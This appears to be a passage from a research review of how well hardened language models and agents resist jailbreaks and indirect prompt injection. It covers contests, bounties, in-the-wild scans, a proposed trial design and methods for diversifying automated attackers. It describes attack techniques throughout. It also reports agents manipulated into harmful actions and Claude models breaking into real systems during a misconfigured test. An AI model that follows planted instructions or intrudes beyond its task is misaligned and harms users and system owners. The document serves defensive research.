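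Finding a jailbreak that worked across every subject tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that an attacker using its tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. Every weakness it found belonged to a class of attack that other developers already defend against. Some of the jailbreaks' components came from public forums and would take about 15 minutes to find.

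FAR.AI's failure to break GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with the Institute's success, because they searched differently. FAR.AI recombined known components, held some attacks back, and based its headline costs on a low-effort attacker. The Institute used experts who could adapt as they learned, and OpenAI had blocked the jailbreaks they reported before the release. FAR.AI found that for some models expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. The $14,000 is therefore a lower limit for one way of searching, and a skilled person might spend much less.

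An attacker can also choose which model to use. If Grok 4.5 can help with a task as well as GPT-5.6 Sol can, misuse costs closer to $58 than $14,000, however much OpenAI spends on safeguards. This applies mainly to jailbreaks, because someone planting a prompt injection usually has to beat whichever model the victim uses.

### What a developer can do in reply

Defenders would be partly right to object that Nasr and colleagues mostly broke small academic defences. The broken filters were mostly small classifiers, and each defence was tested alone, while a commercial service uses several together. Anthropic's models also resisted most of the automated attacks in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. But Model Armor, a commercial product from Google, failed while protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro.

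The objection became harder to sustain in February 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute presented a new attack. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, describes an automated method that gets past the strongest safeguards in commercial use, including the type of classifier that had survived thousands of hours of human red-teaming. The method doesn't need gradients or the classifier's scores, so outsiders can try it without privileged access.

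A better reply is that a developer can attack its own model first, with more resources than almost anyone else. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used over 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running one A100 chip for 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI also keeps GPT-Red private, so attackers have to build their own equivalent.

Yet the Institute's experts needed only hours to find jailbreaks that OpenAI's search had not prevented. Despite its large gains against injections, GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than GPT-5.5 when automated attackers tried to jailbreak it over several turns with the product's filters switched off. A study by Howe and colleagues, which Panfilov and colleagues cite, found that attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders who used it for adversarial training. A developer may therefore need far more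 computing power than its attackers to keep up.

Developers can also watch what attackers do. OpenAI has automated systems that look for suspicious patterns across conversations, because a single message may seem harmless. An automated search produces many failed attempts, and a developer can ban the account behind them. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the developer bans an account after five attempts, one account gives the attacker about a 5% chance of success, compared with near certainty over 1,000 attempts. The attacker would need 14 accounts to reach a 50% chance, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open new ones.

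Bans are much less useful against indirect injections, because the attacker puts text on a web page or in an email and the victim's account processes it. Attackers can also rehearse on their own agent, playing both attacker and victim, and risk only an account they can replace.

OpenAI argues that an attacker needs more than one success, because causing severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, and says it has placed barriers along the whole chain. If a project had ten steps, each needing a separate jailbreak with a 50% chance of success, an attacker with one try at each step would complete about one project in 1,000. The argument is strong when the steps are independent, but a universal jailbreak removes much of that independence, and the ones the Institute found in GPT-5.6 worked throughout long tasks.

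The developer's most important advantage is probably that it can respond again when an attacker adapts. It can retrain a filter, replace a model or withdraw a service, so an attacker's discovery may work for only a few days. Anthropic, for example, redeployed Claude Fable 5 worldwide after the jailbreak that had prompted export controls. OpenAI tests new models on jailbreaks from earlier rounds and reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

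Developers can only patch the jailbreaks they hear about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Criminals have no reason to report theirs. Tighter safeguards also affect ordinary users. OpenAI's cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but the company acknowledges that they interfere with some legitimate work.

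### Models that nobody can recall

Most of these replies fail for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer has no logs and no accounts to ban. Users can switch off any separate filter, and the developer can't patch copies they have already downloaded. Users can also run gradient attacks directly on the model, including the methods that Claudini's agents designed.

Attackers who have a model's weights often don't need a jailbreak, because they can train the model to stop refusing. Panfilov and colleagues did this to 22 open models, using about 1,500 harmful examples, to build their attacker models. Davies reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones in the Institute's tests. Adversarial training can still protect the user of an open-weight agent from prompt injections, because that user has no reason to remove it, but it does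 little against users who want the model to misbehave.

A developer could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that attackers have less to extract. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reported that such filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but that someone who has the missing data might undo it with further training.

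The UK AI Security Institute argues that closed models are still worth protecting. If the most capable models are well defended, there is a delay between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it becomes cheap and widely available, which gives others time to prepare. That delay may be short. In July 2026, the Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

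## Evidence from deployed systems

Developers designed, ran and graded most of the tests in which hardened models did well. In a deployed product, the model has access to real accounts and tools, and attackers aren't limited to a test plan. It therefore matters how often people attack these products and what happens when they do.

In one small example, GPT-Red attacked the agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI first gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulated copy of the agent to practise on, and let it see which tools the copy used. GPT-Red then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, the lowest the system allowed, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

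This shows that weaknesses found in simulation can also exist in the real product. Most outsiders wouldn't have such a close copy to test attacks on, although a customer could test them on the product itself at little risk. There is less evidence on whether the fixes worked. OpenAI disclosed the flaws and said new safeguards were still being tested, but its announcement includes no results from a second attack.

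Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) retested their repairs in *Agent Hacks Agents*. They attacked Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, in isolated test environments, using three open-weight models instead of the vendors' own. Only the software around the model was the commercial product, so the results apply more to that software than to Claude or GPT.

In one study, the attacker is an AI agent that writes down, before each attack, why it should work, what condition makes it possible and what observation would prove the explanation wrong. The agent keeps an explanation only after confirming it at least three times. The researchers used the resulting 117 explanations to make one attempt at each unseen test case. These attempts succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best rival search method. Replaying the attacks that came with the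 benchmarks worked about 37% of the time, so much of the weakness was already publicly known.

Mao and colleagues then wrote a few patches to remove the conditions the attacks depended on, for example by checking authorisation before any privileged action. They tested the patches on AgentHazard, a benchmark in which the user leads the agent into harmful work over several turns. The attacks' average success rate fell from about 76% to 35%. That is a large improvement, but the attacks were written before the patches existed, and an attacker who adapted to the patches would probably do better. AgentHazard's attacks are also closer to jailbreaks than to indirect injections, so the result is little evidence of how well the patches would protect an agent that reads hostile web pages.

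Outside researchers also attack commercial agents on their own initiative. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days. Their targets included Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. Such reports prove that an attack is possible, but they can't show whether agents are becoming harder to break, because researchers rarely publish failed attacks.

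### Contests and bounties

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its reply to the user. OpenAI later rebuilt this contest to compare GPT-Red with people.

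Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, an average of about 324 per scenario. If those attempts had been spread evenly and each had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken the model in about 30 scenarios. The actual number was less than half that, either because the model's weaknesses were concentrated in a few scenarios or because participants concentrated their attempts there.

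The open-weight models were generally easier to break, even the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign, the trained defence that Nasr and colleagues had also broken.

For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, so participants were not finding it harder to succeed as the contest went on. This doesn't mean that they kept finding new techniques, since reusing one reliable trick would produce the same pattern.

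*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes an earlier contest that collected 1.8 million attacks on agents running 22 models. More than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3.3%, which is almost the same rate as in the later contest. Comparing the two rates does not show whether agents became more secure, because the models, scenarios and rules were all different, and an overall success rate also depends on which models participants chose to attack.

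Dziemian and colleagues regard their success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted text, because participants could read the conversation so far and knew which action to aim for, whereas most real attackers would have to guess. But the prize pool was only $40,000, less than $5 for each successful attack. Somebody who expected to steal valuable credentials could put much more work into each attempt, so the bound holds only for the level of effort participants made.

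The best-known bounty for harmful-content jailbreaks tested filters built by Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trains these filters on text that language models write from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. An automated red-teamer, given descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, supplies more training examples. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to all ten of its questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

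Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got the guarded model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. When the researchers required detail similar to the unguarded model's, the best participant got answers to six questions.

This is stronger evidence than a developer's own test, because the participants were outsiders with a reason to succeed. However, the version they attacked refused far too many harmless requests for Anthropic to use it in a product. The company then built improved filters, which added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic. In an automated test on chemical weapons, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of training with these filters, compared with 14% without them.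 But the thousands of hours of human attacks were on the earlier version, not the one with the low refusal rate.

The bounty also exposed a fault outside the filters. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but a programming error had let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged the answer. A test of the filter alone would have missed this error. The UK AI Security Institute's automated boundary-point method later got past the same type of classifier, so the human result was not conclusive either.

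Gray Swan, which ran the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, has since raised the prizes. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the firm opened a $300,000 contest for indirect injections in October, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, says that contestants in the first arena in 2024 often defeated the safeguards of open models from Chinese laboratories within minutes. He says they needed many hours for the best-guarded commercial models but usually succeeded within about a day, and that models have become substantially more robust since then.

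Fredrikson also says that fewer people are able and willing to attack the leading models, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The top contestant in the original arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Results from different years are therefore hard to compare, because a lower success rate could mean that models have improved, the task has become harder to set up, or the contest has lost some of its best attackers.

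A bounty measures what a particular group of people can do for a particular prize before a deadline. Suppose an expert expects to need 100 hours for a 5% chance at $15,000. The expected pay is $7.50 an hour, so many professionals will decline unless they enjoy the work or want the reputation. Someone who already has a working jailbreak may keep it, because submitting it helps the developer block it. Criminals and intelligence agencies have no reason to take part.

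Contest participants have some advantages over real attackers. They have permission, so they can fail thousands of times without losing their accounts, and the organisers often tell them whether an attack worked. It is hard to know whether these advantages outweigh the absence of attackers who don't take part. Contests are more reliable for comparing models under the same conditions. Dziemian and colleagues, for instance, hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, so a model's reputation could not influence how many people attacked it.

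### Counting attacks in the wild

The most careful count of real attacks in 2026 uses data from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Many projects there use agents to sort bug reports and review proposed changes, and anyone with an account can write text for those agents to read. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents.

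The search found 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen tried to steal the agent's secrets, such as access keys. Sixteen tried to make it do something else for the attacker's benefit, and eight tried to forge its verdict on a bug report or a change. More than half addressed a specific kind of agent that the project was running, and nine named that agent's tools or output fields, which the attacker must have looked up first. Of the 43 attacks, 19 targeted projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic.

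Nakibly and Babo had a complete record of new bug reports and proposed changes for June to September 2026. The monthly counts of attacks were 15, 5, 8 and 4, and eleven of the June attacks came from one account on one day. These numbers are far too small to show a trend or the effect of any one hardened model.

The attacks were also not very effective. Nakibly and Babo replayed them against five models acting as the targeted agents, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None worked after the researchers removed the hidden comments from the text, which requires no adversarial training. But many projects use hidden comments to coordinate their own agents, and removing them would break that coordination too.

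On the wider web, injections are more common but mostly have other aims. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), the scan cited in Damianakis and Psounis's survey, covered 1.2 billion web addresses and found 12,075 injections on 285 hosts. Site operators had placed about four fifths of them. Some wanted to stop AI systems from copying their content, while others wanted to detect bots or improve their reputations. The researchers also tested 100 injections, each in four page formats, on 13 models asked to summarise the page. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%). The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for closed commercial ones.

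Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes a Google post reporting a 32% rise in malicious prompt injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Google mostly found individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks, and it saw few of the advanced methods from published research. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents, which could change this pattern.

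None of these counts of planted text shows how often a deployed agent obeyed an injection and harmed somebody. Public records of such incidents are sparse. In August 2026, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, ranked prompt injection as the greatest risk to language-model applications, based on practitioners' judgement. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports OWASP's statement that injection would not make the top ten if it ranked risks by recorded incidents. According to OWASP, teams "fight injection hard", so fewer clear cases reach a public database.

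A low count of incidents may mean that defences are stopping many attacks, but it could also mean that few people are trying or that victims don't notice. Hardening is doing a great deal of good if it is stopping many attacks, but it has had little chance to if hardly anyone is attacking. When OpenAI patches a flaw in its browser agent before anyone exploits it, there is no incident to count.

### What the counts miss

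Each search misses some kinds of attack. Nakibly and Babo looked only for hidden text, so they would not have counted an injection in plain view. For comments and earlier months, they relied on an archive that by August 2026 held only about 2% of the bug reports appearing on GitHub. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases in a public archive of web pages. They could miss attacks in other languages, attacks with new wording, and injections that a website shows only to AI agents. Google did not search social media, which it left for a separate study.

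Some errors can overstate the number of malicious attacks. Six of the 43 GitHub attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack works, so some of the attackers may have been researchers. When Nakibly and Babo tried the keyword method on a month of GitHub text, 116 of the 123 candidates they checked by hand were false alarms, many of them from people discussing or testing for prompt injection.

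The attacks that researchers find are likely to be cruder than the ones they miss, because skilled attackers take more trouble to avoid detection. A model will therefore probably resist the injections in these collections better than it resists the best real attackers.

Victims' reports are biased too, and by different amounts for different models. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, replies met the organisers' standard for concealment in about 53% of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, and about 24% for Opus 4.5. If each model took the harmful action 100 times, and users reported every case that was visible in the reply and no others, they would report about 47 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 76 for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 would then look less safe only because its replies concealed fewer attacks. The gap may be smaller outside the contest, which rewarded attackers for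 concealment, but a developer can't assume that the same share of incidents goes unreported before and after hardening.

### When attackers choose another model

Even an accurate count of incidents on one product can be misleading if attackers switch to another model, as jailbreakers easily can. In Scale AI's tests of cyber misuse, the leading open-weight model gave harmful answers to 44% of prompts, while every closed frontier model did so for under 16%. Oathout and colleagues conclude that an attacker refused by one model "will turn to a more permissive model".

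Suppose people send 1,000 harmful requests a month to a model that answers 16% of them, and its developer then reduces that to 1%. If everyone keeps using that model, the number of harmful answers falls from 160 to 10. If 200 of the requests move to a model that answers 44%, the total across both models is 96. If more than about 350 move, the total is higher than it was originally. In every case, the developer would record a reduction of about 94% or more on its own model.

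Harmful answers are not all equally useful, since a weaker model's attack code might not run. Some attackers also prefer the most capable tool available. Oathout and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding tool against roughly thirty organisations. The AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. If an open-weight model had worked as well, the group would have had little reason to use a product whose owner could monitor it and cut off its access. Hardening a leading model therefore probably hinders such groups, though by less as open-weight models improve.

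Someone who plants an indirect injection can't choose which model the victim uses, but can choose which models to write the attack for. Hardening one agent doesn't make the planted text any more dangerous to the others. Dziemian and colleagues found that practically none of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, also worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

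As long as many people use weaker agents, an attacker can profit from simple attacks and ignore the strongest models. Users of the strongest models would then suffer few incidents partly because other people are easier targets. If everybody switched to the same hardened model, attackers would have a reason to look for ways to break it, and the incident rate could rise even if the model stayed the same.

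### A trial of hardening in use

None of this evidence compares hardened and unhardened versions of the same product facing the same attackers at the same time. A developer could make that comparison during a staged release, in which a new model reaches some customers before others. The developer would train two versions of the model that differ only in whether their training included attacks from the automated red-teamer.

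The developer would randomly assign customers to the two versions and keep the filters, tools and permissions the same for both. It should assign whole organisations rather than single sessions, because one poisoned document can affect many people in the same company. The unhardened version would have to be at least as safe as the model already in use, so that nobody lost protection by taking part. The developer would stop the trial if one version proved clearly worse.

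The main result would be the number of confirmed incidents per million sessions. An incident would be a case in which the agent followed planted instructions to do something the user did not want. Reviewers who didn't know which version was involved would check each suspected incident, and would also check a random sample of ordinary sessions for unnoticed attacks. The developer would also measure how many legitimate tasks each version completed.

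Agents also cause harm with no attacker present, and a search for injections does not test for this. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes how Claude models broke into real systems during tests that a configuration error had connected to the internet. The trial should count such cases separately.

Suppose the two versions handle equal traffic, and reviewers confirm 40 incidents with the unhardened version and 25 with the hardened one. The ratio is 0.625, a drop of 37.5%. If incidents are independent, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio is

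exp[ ln(25/40) ± 1.96·√(1/25 + 1/40) ],

which runs from about 0.38 to 1.03. The data are compatible with a drop of more than 60%, but also with no improvement at all. With ten times as many incidents and the same ratio, the interval would narrow to between 0.53 and 0.73, and the benefit would be clear. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size, the trial would need about 150 incidents in total.

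Incidents are often not independent. The eleven GitHub attacks from one account, for example, are closer to one piece of evidence than to eleven. The developer should group incidents by attacker or campaign where it can, even though this widens the interval.

Collecting 150 incidents could take an enormous amount of traffic. On GitHub, about one item in 3.3 million contained a hidden attack, and the most vulnerable model that Nakibly and Babo describe followed the instructions in 19% of them. An agent running that model and reading items at random would be successfully attacked about once every 17 million items. Attackers concentrate on prominent projects, so some agents would encounter attacks much more often, but a trial that relied on real incidents might still run for a long time without a clear answer.

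The developer could speed this up by planting its own test injections, with customers' consent, in material that the customers' agents would read anyway. Each injection would tell the agent to do something harmless, such as open a page on the developer's server. Suppose 10,000 agents running each version read a test injection, and 100 unhardened and 50 hardened agents follow it. The ratio of the hardened rate to the unhardened rate is 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.36 to 0.70. This measures resistance during real work much more precisely than the incident count does, but it covers only attacks that the developer thought of, so the tests should also include injections written by outsiders who played no part in the training.

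Planted tests would also show how many successful attacks the developer fails to notice. Suppose its monitoring catches 80% of the test injections that fool the unhardened version but only 50% of those that fool the hardened one, perhaps because only subtle attacks still work on it. If the same rates apply to real attacks, the 40 confirmed incidents on the unhardened version and the 25 on the hardened one each correspond to about 50 successful attacks. The apparent improvement would then be entirely due to poorer detection. Differences in detection could also hide a real improvement, so the developer needs a separate detection rate for each version.

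A short trial could also miss how attackers adapt. If the hardened version handles only a small share of the traffic, few attackers will bother to study it. The developer could increase that share in stages and check whether the hardened version's advantage shrinks.

Testing defenses against jailbreaks requires a different design from random assignment by account, because an attacker who gets the hardened version can open another account and may get the unhardened one. If half of new accounts get each version, an attacker who opens five has a 97% chance of getting the unhardened version at least once. The developer would do better to switch whole regions from one version to the other on randomly chosen dates and count the accounts that received dangerous help. The developer would still not see people who had moved to another company's model, so other developers would have to share their counts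 for the same period.

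## Whether many successful attacks are many different attacks

Training a model on thousands of attacks may teach it little if nearly all of them work the same way. A search that keeps reusing one good technique can still have a high success rate and produce a large training set, so the problem is easy to miss. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from ASPIRE, a system for red-teaming agents. One version of its search only refined attacks that had shown promise, and another only explored new ones. The refining search succeeded more often (45.5% versus 40.0%), but it found 24 distinct vulnerabilities while the exploring search found 81.

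### How success narrows a search

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) attributes mode collapse to a shortage of successes. Against a strong defence, almost all of an attacker's early attempts fail. Each of the few that succeed combines a technique with a particular tone, length and opening phrase, and training makes that whole combination more likely. The attacker's next attempts are then more alike and less likely to find a different technique, so its next successes resemble the last ones.

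Yin and colleagues track this process through the attacker's entropy,

H = −Σ p·log p,

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens and p is the probability that the attacker gives each one. Entropy is zero when the attacker always picks the same token and highest when every token is equally likely. When they trained an attacker with the standard group-relative recipe against a small version of MetaSecAlign, its entropy collapsed and its success rate stayed near zero.

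Their own attacker, also called PISmith, is trained differently. It gets a bonus for entropy when entropy falls below a set level, and the bonus is larger when few attacks succeed. Successful attacks also count for more in training when they are rare. These changes make PISmith much better at breaking strong defences, but they do less for variety. The bonus shrinks to a small base value once attacks succeed often enough, which is when the attacker has found a technique worth repeating. The extra weight on rare successes may also make the attacker more likely to repeat whatever worked first.

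In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) dealt with the shortage differently. They trained their attacker, RL-Hammer, against an easy model and a robust one at the same time, so it could learn from the easy model while still failing against the robust one. They also removed the usual penalty for drifting away from the model that training started with. RL-Hammer's injections succeeded in 98% of test cases against GPT-4o, but each trained attacker tended to settle on the same pattern for every goal. Sometimes the pattern was a fixed piece of text before and after the goal, which anyone could have reused without the attacker.

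Different training runs settled on different patterns. One attacker was polite and deferential, while another gave stern commands. So more than one technique worked, but the search in each run ended after finding one.

### Why rewards for different text don't help

Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the attacker for attacks that differed from one another, and measured the difference in four ways. Two measures compared the attacks' words. A third compared their embeddings, which are lists of numbers a model computes from texts, with similar numbers for similar meanings. For the fourth, GPT-4o-mini rated how alike the attacks were. Each reward improved the score it was based on, and the attacks still succeeded at least 97% of the time.

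When Wen and colleagues read the attacks, however, they often found the same technique presented differently. An attacker rewarded for using different words varied its capitalization and phrasing. Its attacks' word-overlap score fell from 0.56 to 0.02, but their embedding similarity rose from 0.65 to 0.72. An attacker rewarded for different embeddings put random trivia questions before the same injection, which lowered embedding similarity to 0.36.

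The trivia questions also distorted GPT-4o-mini's similarity scores. It gave those attacks 0.01, compared with 0.96 for attacks from the attacker with no reward for variety. Irrelevant text can therefore distort a language model's judgments too, so using one as the judge is not enough to solve the problem.

These rewards fail because a single technique can be worded in an enormous number of ways. An attack containing 20 words that each have one good synonym has more than a million versions, so an attacker can keep producing new text without a new technique. PISmith's entropy bonus has the same weakness because it measures how unpredictable the attacker's token choices are, regardless of how the attack works.

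Embeddings look more promising, but they mostly reflect a text's subject. In their survey of injection techniques, Damianakis and Psounis grouped attacks by their embeddings and compared the groups with their own technique labels. The match improved when they instructed the embedding model to represent how a text was built and ignore what it asked for, but agreement was still only about halfway between chance and a perfect match.

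### A larger training set and a weaker defence

If many successful attacks are copies of a few, training on more of them may not make a model more robust. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this for indirect prompt injection in *PIPETTE*. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith on 560 training scenarios, saved every successful attack, and trained the attacked models on each collection. The models were Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, both small and open-weight.

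They then tested the trained models on 40 AgentDojo scenarios whose tasks had not appeared in training, using three attacks that were also new to the models. ChatInject is a static attack that imitates the formatting of a conversation. The other two were TAP and the evolutionary search that Nasr and colleagues used, each with about 250 attempts per scenario. For each trained model, He and colleagues report the result of the most successful attack.

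Reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks left Qwen3-4B easier to hijack than the same training on RL-Hammer's, even though PISmith had found more successful attacks against it. PISmith broke 385 of the 560 training scenarios (68.75%) and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 187 (33.39%) and produced 4,282. Qwen3-4B could be hijacked in 19 of the 40 test scenarios after training on PISmith's collection, and in 11 after training on RL-Hammer's.

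The sample is small. A rough test of the difference between 19 and 11 out of 40 gives

z = (0.475 − 0.275) / √(0.375 × 0.625 × 2/40) ≈ 1.85,

just short of the 1.96 that researchers usually require. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the two collections were equally good. The test also treats the two results as coming from separate sets of scenarios, when in fact both models faced the same 40. The right test depends on how far the two lists of broken scenarios overlap. If PISmith's 19 included all of RL-Hammer's 11, the probability would be under 1%, but if the lists had nothing in common it would be about 20%.

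PISmith's larger collection did worse in three of the four set-ups, but nearly all the evidence that it was worse comes from one of them. The differences in the other three set-ups were tiny. For Llama-8B, PISmith's collection led to one more hijacked scenario after reinforcement learning and two more after supervised fine-tuning. For Qwen3-4B after supervised fine-tuning, it led to one fewer.

That comparison may also reflect how many tasks each model completes. With no attack present, the Qwen3-4B model trained on PISmith's attacks completed 61% of ordinary tasks, and the one trained on RL-Hammer's attacks completed 55%. An agent that completes more tasks may also carry out more of an attacker's instructions.

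The study therefore doesn't establish that extra attacks make a model weaker. But it gives good reason not to judge a training set by its size or by the success rate of the attacker that produced it, because PISmith's large lead on both brought no visible benefit. The same group reported a similar problem in an earlier paper, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). According to Damianakis and Psounis, when generated attacks that clustered around two templates were added to a model's training, the success rate of an unseen kind of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

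### Building a dictionary of techniques

To check whether RL-Hammer and PISmith kept producing the same attacks, He and colleagues used a measure that ignores wording. They adapted it from jailbreak research, and it has five steps.

1. A language model reads each successful attack and lists the techniques in it. For every technique, it writes a short explanation of how the text redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.

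2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a list of numbers. Because the explanations describe how the attacks work, two attacks with no words in common can end up close together.

3. A program looks for a small set of basic techniques, the dictionary, from which it can rebuild all the explanations. It minimises

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁,

where the columns of X are the explanations, the columns of D are the dictionary entries, and Γ records how much of each entry goes into each explanation. The first term is the error in rebuilding the explanations. The second adds a cost for every entry used, so that most explanations need only a few. PIPETTE's dictionary has 32 entries, and a language model gives each one a name and a description.

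4. To test a new attack, the program finds the mixture of entries that best rebuilds its explanation. A language model then looks at the five most important entries and rates from 1 to 5 how completely they account for the attack. The rating becomes a score from 0, for an attack that the dictionary can't explain, to 1, for one that it explains fully.

5. During training, the attacker earns an extra reward for successful attacks that the dictionary explains badly:

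coverage reward = success × (1 − score),

where success is 1 or 0. A successful attack with a score of 0.25 earns 0.75, and another copy of a familiar technique earns almost nothing. Failed attacks also earn nothing, so the attacker can't collect the reward by writing nonsense.

The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps. If the dictionary never changed, the attacker could find one technique missing from it and repeat it forever. The program also keeps the source material for older entries, since otherwise the attacker could return to an old technique once the dictionary no longer contained it.

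The scores are more useful for comparing two collections than for judging how complete either one is, because they are not percentages of techniques found. Under the grader's instructions, an attack gets a rating of only 2 if the dictionary covers between 30% and 75% of its components, and loses another point if an essential component is missing. An attack can therefore score 0.25, or 0 with that deduction, even when the dictionary covers 70% of its components.

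### What the new reward achieved

He and colleagues first used the measure on the two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. For each one, they built a dictionary from all the attacks it had found so far, updated the dictionary during training, and measured how well it explained the ChatInject attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B. PISmith's score stayed flat or fell after the first 50 steps. With the coverage reward, PIPETTE's attacker eventually reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-8B.

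PISmith's falling score is odd, because a collection that only grows can't lose a technique. He et al. suspect that repeats of a few techniques came to dominate the dictionary and displaced rarer ones. If so, the score depends on how evenly a collection is spread across techniques as well as on which techniques it contains. ChatInject is just one family of attacks, so a high score doesn't mean a collection covers injections in general.

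Models trained on the new attacker's collection did better in every set-up. The table shows how many of the 40 test scenarios the most successful attack broke.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
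| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PIPETTE's collection was also the largest of the three, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, so a large collection can produce a good defence. The low numbers for supervised fine-tuning are less impressive than they look, because it damaged the models. Llama-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training, 30% after fine-tuning on PIPETTE's attacks, and 15% to 16% after fine-tuning on the other two collections.

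The coverage reward may not account for all of the improvement. PIPETTE's attacker practised on 12 scenarios at each training step, while RL-Hammer and PISmith each practised on four. Over 250 steps, it had about 3,000 practice sessions, compared with 1,000 for each of the others, and meeting more situations could have made its attacks more varied even without that reward. He and colleagues acknowledge that the collections differ in size and sampling. Running the same attacker with the coverage reward switched off would be a cleaner test.

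PIPETTE also trains the defender in a new way. Before each action, the model checks whether the text it has just read contains instructions and whether each planned step serves the user's task. Training also scores the model's individual tokens, favouring those that would be more likely after a warning about the injection than after an instruction to obey it.

He and colleagues tested this full method on three models, again using TAP and the evolutionary search on the 40 scenarios. The evolutionary search was the stronger attacker each time:

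| Model | Broken before training | Broken after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10.0% |

The trained models completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, so they had not become safer by refusing to work.

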